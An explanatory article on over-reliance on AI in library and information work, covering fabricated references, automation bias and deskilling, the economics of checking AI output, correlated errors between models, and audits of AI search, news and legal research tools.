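# Over-reliance on AI in Information Work: Unnoticed Errors, Lost Skills and Safeguards

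## What counts as over-reliance on AI in information work

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a wrong output from an AI system when the person had the means to find the error. In information work, the output is usually an answer, a summary, a list of documents or a reference, and the person can often check it using a catalogue, a database or the cited document. Psychologists studied the same behaviour in pilots long before it appeared in libraries. It became a practical concern for people who handle information after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

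An early case came to the Library of Virginia in June 2023, when a researcher asked for a journal article from the 1970s. The librarian Dave Grabarek could not find it in the journal or in any online index. His colleague Rebecca Schneider, who describes the search in the library's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), tried a large database of academic articles and a worldwide library catalogue. She then read through the endnotes of the supposed author's books while Grabarek checked printed bibliographies. The reference looked sound because the journal was real, the issue and date matched, and the author was a noted scholar of American legal history. But the only text that cited the article was a 300-word history piece on a news aggregator site, and only one of the three scholarly sources listed in that piece existed. Schneider concluded from its repetitive prose that someone had generated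 it with ChatGPT.

Only the person who posted the piece over-relied on AI in this story. They could have looked up three references in a few minutes, and apparently did not. The researcher took a reference to a library, as careful readers do. The librarians then did the checking that the poster had skipped, but with much more effort, because they started by assuming that the article existed.

### Who does this work, and what they give to AI

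An information professional is someone whose job is to find, check, organise or supply information for others. This includes librarians, archivists, records managers, legal and medical searchers, and many researchers, journalists and analysts. They now use AI to search, screen (decide which of the documents found are worth reading), summarise, catalogue, answer enquiries and draft.

Library surveys give some idea of how staff use AI. Of the 575 staff who responded to the survey in Helsinki City Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Finnish Public Libraries* (2026), 57% used AI for translation, 53% for brainstorming and editing text, 36% for finding and summarising information, and 19% to support customer service. A few used Annif, a program that suggests subject headings. De Gruyter Brill's *What 311 academic librarians from 31 countries told us about AI* lists writing help, summarising,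 initial searches and creating catalogue data among the most common uses. Two-thirds of the 272 US librarians surveyed in Luo's *How Librarians Are Using Generative AI* (2025), including some in law, medicine and government, had used generative AI at work. Frequency of use varies widely. In OCLC's *What 698 Library Leaders Are Telling Us About AI* (2026), 24% of US library directors used AI daily and 36% seldom or never used it.

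### How an AI system arrives at an answer

Most of these tools contain a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model until it is good at predicting the next word. Given a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. When it answers from training alone, it looks nothing up and has no library of its training documents to consult.

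AI tools can easily produce plausible references because scholars' names, journal titles and volume numbers follow regular patterns, but no step checks the results against a catalogue. Schneider asked ChatGPT for an article on the singer Ella Fitzgerald with sources. Of the four it listed, one had a real author and title but the wrong publisher, one gave a children's book the wrong author, and two were wholly fictional. Maguire (2026) explains in *What is an AI hallucination?*, a help page from the San Diego State University library, that a tool that makes such errors is generating text from patterns, as it was designed to.

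In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI system searches for information before it writes an answer. ScottAI, the enquiry service that Carnegie Mellon University's library launched in July 2025, is a typical example. According to CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), the system first interprets the question, then chooses the source most likely to hold the answer, such as the catalogue or the university archives. It searches that source and turns the results into a conversational reply. "Deep research" products run many such searches and write a long report with citations.

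The search adds retrieved documents to the LLM's input. The LLM still generates the final text word by word, so the text can depart from those documents.

### Three errors, and why omission is the hardest to see

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work, case or record that does not exist. AI models are prone to fabricating references when they answer from training alone, and they still do it when they can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and agents with web search, all since superseded, and found that 3–13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. The researchers suspect that some systems create new addresses by combining patterns from those they have retrieved, but could not inspect the products to confirm this.

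An answer is ungrounded if its cited sources do not fully support it, even if it is true. An LLM without search can produce an ungrounded answer by citing a real book for a claim that isn't in the book. An LLM with search can do so in at least two ways, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes. The answer may depart from what the system read, or it may match what the system read but cite the wrong source.

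AI answers can also rest on outdated sources. In February 2026 a user asked ScottAI whether the library offered audiobook streaming. It answered yes, and did so again when the user questioned the answer. It had relied on a 2019 news item from the library's own website, which was genuine but too old to show what the library offered in 2026. Haoyong Lan, the librarian who built ScottAI, has since connected it to live library systems.

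Omission, the third error, means that relevant documents are missing from the answer. It is measured by recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. An LLM working from training alone can leave out anything it did not learn or does not happen to generate. A system with search can miss a document because the query was poor, it searched the wrong source, or the document ranked too low to be passed on. Kevin Schott's study in the *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026) concerned summaries that a social science search engine generated from its five top-ranked results, so a document ranked sixth could not be included.

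The classic demonstration predates LLMs. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied a keyword search system holding just under 40,000 documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information. Paralegals ran and revised the searches until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that they included more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then took random samples of unretrieved documents from parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold relevant material. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from.

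Across the 40 requests used for measurement, recall averaged 20%, meaning the lawyers had a fifth of the relevant documents when they believed they had three-quarters. Their confidence is easy to understand, because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant and they could not see what they had missed. Blair and Maron attributed the low recall to the difficulty of guessing the exact words that a useful document will contain. Newer systems also match by meaning, which eases that difficulty, but searchers still can't see the relevant documents a system fails to retrieve.

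Omissions are harder to catch than the other two errors because nothing in the answer shows that a document is missing. A suspicious reader can look up a reference or compare the answer with its source, but finding a missing document takes a second search by a different method. A written summary may hide the gap better than a list of results, because it reads as complete.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

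*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. A journalist who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer ten minutes before a deadline, and one who trusts it may still check the answer.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or redo correct AI output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects a correct AI diagnosis. A librarian who retranslates a notice that software had already translated correctly makes the same mistake, with lower stakes. Appropriate reliance lies between over-reliance and under-reliance. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), it requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

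Over-reliance does not depend on how much someone uses the tool. An archivist who runs a thousand pages a day through transcription software, and checks enough of them to know its error rate, may be relying on it appropriately. Someone who consults a chatbot once a year and prints a quotation it invented is relying on it too much.

Judging reliance by whether the output turned out to be right can classify a sensible decision as over-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a task on which the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. An unsure person who defers to the AI is acting sensibly, but the AI will still be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, and accepting its answer in that case would count as over-reliance if judged by outcome. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so they consider reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do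 better than the person, given what the person knows beforehand.

Judging reliance by outcome suits experiments, where researchers plant errors and count how many people accept them. Counting only errors that the person could have found makes this standard less unfair. A working professional needs a strategy, and in information work can often check an answer instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of the check. If one reference in fifty is false and each takes a minute to look up, fifty minutes of work catches one false reference on average, which is worth it for a court filing but perhaps not for a private reading list. Some of Helsinki City Library's respondents found that verifying an AI answer took longer than an ordinary search, so for them going back to the catalogue was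 not a failure to rely on AI appropriately.

### The habits behind it

Four terms describe how people come to depend on a tool too much, and they are easily confused.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It has two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a cataloguer accepts an unsuitable subject heading despite having the book to check it against. In an error of omission, the person misses something the machine did not flag, as when a medical searcher leaves an important trial out of a review because the screening tool had not marked it as relevant. Complacency, which overlaps with automation bias, means checking a system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. A law librarian who verified every citation in the first month and none by the sixth has probably become complacent.

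Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to an outside tool. An analyst who asks a chatbot for the argument of a long report instead of working it out is offloading. So is anyone who uses an index, and few would object to that. Offloading becomes a problem if it leads to deskilling, which means losing a skill because a tool now does the task. For example, a searcher who used to build complex database queries may no longer be able to after two years of typing plain questions. A new colleague who never learned to build them has no earlier skill to recover.

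Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from over-dependence, a settled pattern of letting the system do what one could do oneself. Either can occur without the other. They also concede that some lost skills matter little. Calculators have slowed people's mental arithmetic, but they are very reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. Whether losing the ability to search or judge sources matters as little depends partly on how reliable the tools are, which changes with each new model.

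### Four possible harms

The most obvious harm is an unnoticed error that passes into an answer, a catalogue or a legal brief, where the next reader has less reason to doubt it. Staff can also lose skills, and work can stop when a supplier withdraws the tool, changes it or has a breakdown, if nobody on the staff can do the task by hand. Even a perfectly accurate tool could cause these last two harms, so accuracy audits cannot show whether they are happening.

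The remaining harm falls on other people. Grabarek and Schneider spent their time on an article that someone else's chatbot had made up, and WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports that such requests are increasing. Archives are affected most. A published article normally appears in indexes and other people's footnotes, so its absence from them is evidence that it does not exist, but a single letter may be in a box that nobody has fully described. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia, quoted in Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, says it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist. The library expected to tell users that it must limit the time it spends on verification, so a reader with a genuine but obscure request may get a shorter search.

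## Why people check less as tools improve: the theory

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained what goes wrong when a person supervises a machine that does most of the job. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument applies with little change to a library that delegates its routine searches to AI.

Engineers may automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. They automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring the process and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder than the old job because the process is already behaving abnormally and the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they learn to control a process only by acting and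 seeing the result. Experienced operators who have only been monitoring may therefore have lost the skill they need to take over.

She also worried about the next generation of supervisors. The first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, and their successors would have no chance to build those skills. A law librarian who wrote database queries for fifteen years may sense that an AI search has missed a line of cases. Someone hired last year to supervise the same tool searches by hand only when it has failed, and those searches are the worst ones to learn on.

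Bainbridge also cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A harder problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator who must check it. The operator cannot follow those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

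That objection applies to only some information work. A plant operator may have seconds to react, while a cataloguer can stop and open the book. Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't have found an obscure article can confirm in a minute that it exists. The objection is more serious when a librarian has to approve an AI tool's screening of 20,000 abstracts or judge whether a summary has left anything out.

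Two of her recommendations are hard to apply to today's tools. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. But a fabricated reference has the same format as a real one, so the failure is not obvious. She also thought that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. An institution that bought a tool to save staff time will not readily set aside that time for practice.

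### Complacency as a matter of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Researchers had usually treated them as separate problems.

Complacency appears when people have to divide their attention between manual tasks and an automated one. They pay less attention to the automated task because it seems to be going well. In a 2005 simulation that the review covers, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device. Automation bias can arise in a similar way, when a person has contrary evidence on the screen but does not properly take it in.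 Experts are prone to both problems, and practice alone does not remove them.

Long periods of reliability make people more complacent, because each check that finds no error makes further checking seem less necessary. Complacency drops sharply when a system's reliability varies over time, presumably because people keep seeing it fail.

A reference librarian with a queue at the desk and an AI answer carrying six citations is in the same position. The librarian can see the people waiting but can't see whether any of the citations are false without checking them. Serving the queue first may even be right, because checking a reliable system less often is a sensible use of time, though deciding how much less often takes some arithmetic.

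### When a check pays

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss if the error passes, and c the cost of checking. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error rate above which checking pays: c / (d × L).

Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error creates 100 minutes of later work for someone. Checking then saves time overall only if the tool is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If the tool is wrong in 10% of answers, a 5-minute check saves 8 minutes of later work on average, but if it is wrong in 4%, the same check saves only 3.2 minutes.

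Someone who followed this rule exactly would check every answer from the weaker tool and none from the better one. The share of answers with an uncaught error would double, from 2% to 4%, but the average time lost per answer would fall from 7 minutes (5 of checking and 2 of expected loss from errors) to 4. A rise in uncaught errors therefore does not prove that people have become careless.

This reasoning assumes that the person who checks also bears the loss, but often someone else does. If checkers bear only a tenth of the loss, or 10 minutes, checking saves them time only when the tool is wrong more than 62.5% of the time. Nobody would keep using such a tool, so they never check. With the tool that is wrong in 10% of answers, everyone together then loses 10 minutes per answer instead of 7, and readers bear most of the loss. For example, two librarians in Virginia lost hours to the phantom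 article, while the person who posted its citation online lost nothing. A manager who counts only enquiries answered per hour has a similar effect, because each check lowers a staff member's count.

Bainbridge's argument about skill applies to the same calculation. A searcher who is out of practice takes longer to check an answer and finds fewer errors. If d falls from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles to 12.5%, and even the weaker tool is no longer worth checking. Less checking means less practice, which lowers d further.

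### How a better tool can let more errors through

In practice, people usually cut back on checking gradually, rather than switching from checking everything to checking nothing. The table compares three imaginary tools. Users check most of the answers from the worst tool and few from the other two.

| Tool | Answers that are wrong | Answers users check | Errors found when checked | Wrong answers that pass |
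|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 80% | 2.8% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 80% | 3.36% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 80% | 1.68% |

Users of Tool A catch 90% × 80% = 72% of its errors and miss 28%. Since 10% of its answers are wrong, 2.8% of all answers are errors that users miss. Users of Tool B catch only 16% of its errors, so they miss errors in 3.36% of all answers, even though Tool B is wrong less than half as often as Tool A. Users of Tool C check just as lightly but miss fewer errors than users of either other tool. A better tool can therefore make results better or worse, depending on whether accuracy rises faster than checking falls. At Tool B's level of checking, the error rate has to drop below about 3.3% before users do better than they did with Tool A. Users could also match Tool A's result by checking 37.5% of Tool B's answers instead of 20%.

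Tool B may still be worth using. Its users make 70 fewer checks per 100 answers and let through about half an error more, which works out to 125 checks saved for each extra error. At five minutes a check, that saves more than ten hours, which outweighs the extra error unless the error does more harm than losing those hours would.

Users are also likely to overestimate Tool B. Tool A's users catch an error in 7.2% of all answers, and Tool B's users in 0.64%. Tool A's true error rate is two and a half times Tool B's, but its users notice errors more than eleven times as often. People who judge Tool B by the errors they notice, without allowing for how rarely they check, will think it is far better than it is and may check even less.

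The example assumes that people choose at random which answers to check. If they could spot suspicious answers well enough that the 20% they checked contained half the errors, Tool B would leave uncaught errors in only 2.4% of answers, fewer than Tool A. Experiments on error detection can test how well people do this.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* takes its definition of appropriate reliance from Schemmer and colleagues, who also measure it with two numbers. To calculate them, a researcher has people answer a question alone, then shows them the AI's answer and lets them change their own. The calculation leaves out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

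Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who accepts everything the AI suggests scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

Suppose a medical librarian answers 200 questions in this way. She and the AI are both right on 120 and give the same wrong answer on 20. On 40 questions, only the AI is right, and she switches to its answer on 30, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%. On the other 20, only her first answer is right, and she keeps it on 8, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%.

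She finishes with 158 right answers, or 79%, well above the 70% she managed alone and just below the 80% she would have scored by accepting every AI answer. The total does not show that there were 12 cases of over-reliance and 10 of under-reliance, which need opposite remedies.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers another benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's first answers with the information in the AI's. In the example, the AI is right in two out of three disagreements, so if the librarian has only the two answers to go on, her best policy is to side with the AI every time. That would give her a relative self-reliance of zero. Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by outcome therefore applies to this measure too. To beat 80%, she needs further evidence, such as the source itself, to identify the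 disagreements in which her own answer is right.

Both measures require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer. This suits a factual question but not a summary of a long report, because few people would write their own summary first.

### Why a second model is a weak check

An easy way to check an AI answer is to put the question to another AI, but this works well only if the two models make different mistakes. If two models each got 10% of four-option questions wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or about once in 300 questions, so their agreement would be strong evidence that an answer was right.

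Actual models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that shared errors will persist as models improve.

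Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, estimated the value of using a panel of models. Across seven models, all since superseded, the average correlation between errors was 0.285, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A rough formula, N / (1 + (N − 1) × r), converts N models with an average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent models. For these seven, the result is 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285), or about 2.6 independent models.

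The correlation from Nee and colleagues and the 60% from Kim and colleagues come from different tests, so combining them in the two-model example gives only a rough estimate. Both models would be wrong on about 3.6% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 2.1%, roughly six times as often as independent models would.

Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model tested answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of fifteen models answered only 84.3% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often outvoted. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, combining the top models brought only modest gains because they tended to fail on the same questions. Nee and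 colleagues beat the best single model, 96.2% to 95.3%, by weighting each model's vote by its past accuracy, but this method requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how well a panel of models would answer library users' questions, which rarely come with answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. It did find such questions among open-ended mathematics, coding and science problems, where no method of choosing among the models' answers can produce a correct one. One set of science questions moved from the easy group to the hard one when the researchers removed the answer options.

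Having a second model check the work is still better than having no second check, and a different model may catch more errors than the original model reviewing again. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the pieces plus one by a different company's model found only 56.7% of the errors, but two reviews by the original model found even fewer, 42.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a stronger reviewer, not from its being a different model.

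A check is independent if it draws on different evidence. A library catalogue also contains mistakes, but cataloguers made them, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match a chatbot's inventions.

### When overriding the tool adds errors

Checking can do harm as well as waste time, though the theory so far covers only the wasted time. People who look for errors also change some right answers to wrong ones, and the more accurate the tool, the more right answers they could change by mistake.

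The same checker can reduce errors when a tool is weak and add them when it is better. Suppose a checker corrects 80% of wrong answers but also wrongly changes 3% of right ones. If a tool gives 1,000 answers with a 10% error rate, 100 are wrong. The checker fixes 80 and spoils 27, leaving 47 errors. With a 2% error rate, 20 answers are wrong. The checker fixes 16 and spoils about 29, leaving 33 errors. For this checker, reviewing answers adds errors once the tool's error rate falls below about 3.6%. That threshold varies by checker, but if tools keep improving, more of them will fall below it, and a rule that a human must approve every output would then make the output worse.

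Similarly, in the Colombian law test, the votes of weaker models lowered the best model's result. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Blair and Maron's overconfident lawyers show that people make mistakes too, so a person who makes none is the wrong standard for judging the tool.

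This is a good argument for deferring to the tool on matters of judgement, such as whether an abstract is relevant to a review, provided that someone has measured how well both the tool and the staff perform on that kind of material. The argument is much weaker when staff can consult a record. A librarian who looks up an article in the journal's own index will seldom mistake a real article for a fake, so the 3% in the example falls towards zero and the only drawback of checking is the time it takes.

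Average accuracy can also mislead, because a tool's errors often cluster, for instance in questions about recent changes or poorly described archives. A person who knows where the errors cluster can override the tool there and accept its answers elsewhere. If the errors had no pattern, the person could do no better than to follow either the tool or their own judgment, whichever was right more often.

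Knowledge of a tool's reliability has to be kept up to date. Someone who always accepts the tool's answers stops collecting the evidence that justified accepting them. If the supplier changes the model and it gets worse, only people who still compare some answers with their sources are likely to notice.

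## How often AI search and research tools are wrong: audits

Whether an AI answer is worth checking depends on how often the tool is wrong. Auditors measure this by asking the tool a set of questions and judging its answers. In audits published between 2024 and 2026, error rates ranged from 9% to 76%, and differences between the tools explain only part of that range. Some auditors also ask much harder questions than others. Some fail an answer only if its main point is false, while others fail it for a single wrong detail or a link to a page that doesn't support it.

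### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, short AI-written answers, above the links on many of its results pages. The AI startup Oumi tested them for The New York Times on 4,326 questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct in the first round and 91% in the second.

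The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test AI models. Google's system said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism website but named the wrong river.

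*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit in which two AI models judged the overviews. One compared each overview with the known answer. The other, which Oumi built, checked every claim against the passages the overview cited. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it also contained a false detail, and as fully supported only if the cited passages backed every claim. Oumi could retrieve the cited passages for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

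Oumi also compared the two models on 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, and answers that were correct but ungrounded rose from 37% to 56% of all answers. Press reports gave the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but those shares are 42% and 60%. Such a large rise in correct but ungrounded answers is unlikely to be chance, but the 158 questions are under 4% of the full set, and Oumi did not pick them at random.

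If the rise is real, the newer overviews are right more often but harder to check, because a reader who can't find a claim on the cited page has to search again. In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved time if more than 6.25% of answers were wrong. A ten-minute check would save time only if more than 12.5% were wrong, so at an error rate of 9% it would take more time than it saved.

Google called the study flawed because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version that Google has corrected. That addresses the first objection but not the second, which is fair. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so SimpleQA's questions are harder than most searches.

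Some readers also asked how one AI system could reliably judge another. Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand. On 25 correct overviews, the model that checked sources raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of problems. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a model that raised false alarms on one in ten correct overviews would still have a 7% chance of raising none in 25.

A more serious doubt arises because Oumi compared each claim only with the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to. Webb concedes that Google's system may also use other text on the page, so some claims that Oumi counted as unsupported may have had support there.

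### The same product with a different ruler

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending Google searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and looked for each one in the full text of the cited pages.

It found no proper support for 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the source it would loop around without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and overturned two.

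The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites. More than half of the unsupported claims they examined came from overviews that cited such sites. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

The two audits give very different rates per claim and almost the same rate per answer.

| | Oumi's questions | Trending searches |
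|---|---|---|
| Overviews judged | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Average claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Text used for checking | Cited passage | Whole cited page |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 39%, counting only correct ones | 42% |

Longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If unsupported claims fell at random, a Google overview with 13 claims, each with an 89% chance of support, would be fully supported only 22% of the time. The actual figure is 42%, which means that unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. Sources support 89% of claims, but 58% of overviews contain at least one unsupported claim. Neither figure measures accuracy, since an unsupported claim may still be correct.

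Estimates of total errors need the same care. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* includes an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The figure appears to come from multiplying Oumi's 9% error rate by all Google searches, more than 5 trillion a year, as if every search produced an overview. If only 13.7% did, the total would be about 7 million an hour, and that still assumes that people ask questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

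### How ordinary search compares

An error rate means little unless we know how people would have done without AI, and The Decoder pointed out that Oumi had not tested ordinary search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a smaller audit, did test them. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Their researchers wrote 30 questions that assumed the truth of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

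Chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's rejected fewer than half.

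The standard favored search engines because one good link among several bad ones counted as a success, although a reader might never open it. The chatbots' lead over search engines is probably larger than NPR measured, and the summaries' disadvantage smaller. Google objected that people rarely search for such things and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. With only 30 questions, each one changes a tool's score by more than three percentage points.

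Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google has updated some of its answers. Anyone who reran the same 30 questions would now overestimate how much the tools have improved in general.

### Questions about the news

Public broadcasters ran the best-known audit of AI answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC recruited journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to judge more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether each answer separated opinion from fact.

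The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Some 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. An accurate answer could be counted in the 45% because of its sourcing, so that figure is not the share of answers that were false.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three tools averaged about 35%, assuming each tool gave the same number of answers.

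Journalists can judge missing context better than most people, but these journalists worked for organisations with a stake in the result. In their full report, the EBU and BBC also called for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their content. This stake is a reason to give more weight to the 20% with accuracy problems, which an outsider could verify, than to the judgements about context.

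The EBU said in 2025 that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish organisation that studies readership, has since repeated the study. It presented similar results in January 2026, according to Markowska (2026) in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers a larger and more recent set of 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had senior experts in politics, economics and journalism define a good answer, then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. About 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok, though their makers have since replaced the versions tested.

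The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference. The 9% figure is less certain, because judges that disagree with experts 14% of the time could have missed some errors and counted some correct statements as errors. Forum AI also reports that about 90% of answers on the US midterm elections had a material flaw. These flaws included partisan bias, citations of foreign state-controlled media and factual errors. Factual errors appeared in about a third of answers on topics that mattered to voters.

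Claude had the best average score for the quality of its sources, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. Xu and colleagues likewise found little connection between how credible an overview's sources were and how faithfully it reported them. Librarians teach people to judge information by its source, but this advice works less well when software has rewritten the source. Even when an answer links to a respected newspaper, the reader still has to open the article to check that it contains the claim.

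Most audits test each question once. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, so someone who tests a tool once before recommending it to colleagues may miss errors it makes on other days.

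### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search the publishers' own databases of cases and statutes before answering, and in 2023 some publishers claimed that this kept the tools from inventing law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, in spring 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before testing, so they could not select questions the tools had failed.

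Of these questions, 80 covered general legal research, and 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers judged the answers by hand and called an answer hallucinated if it included anything false or cited a source that did not support it. They called it incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no citation for its main claims. A correct answer that covered only part of the question still counted as accurate if its citations supported it.

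In one audit, three AI legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a search function. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions but gave complete answers to fewer than 40%, so at least two in five of its complete answers were hallucinated. A lawyer who ignored the incomplete answers and relied on the rest would have met errors far more often than the 17% rate suggests.

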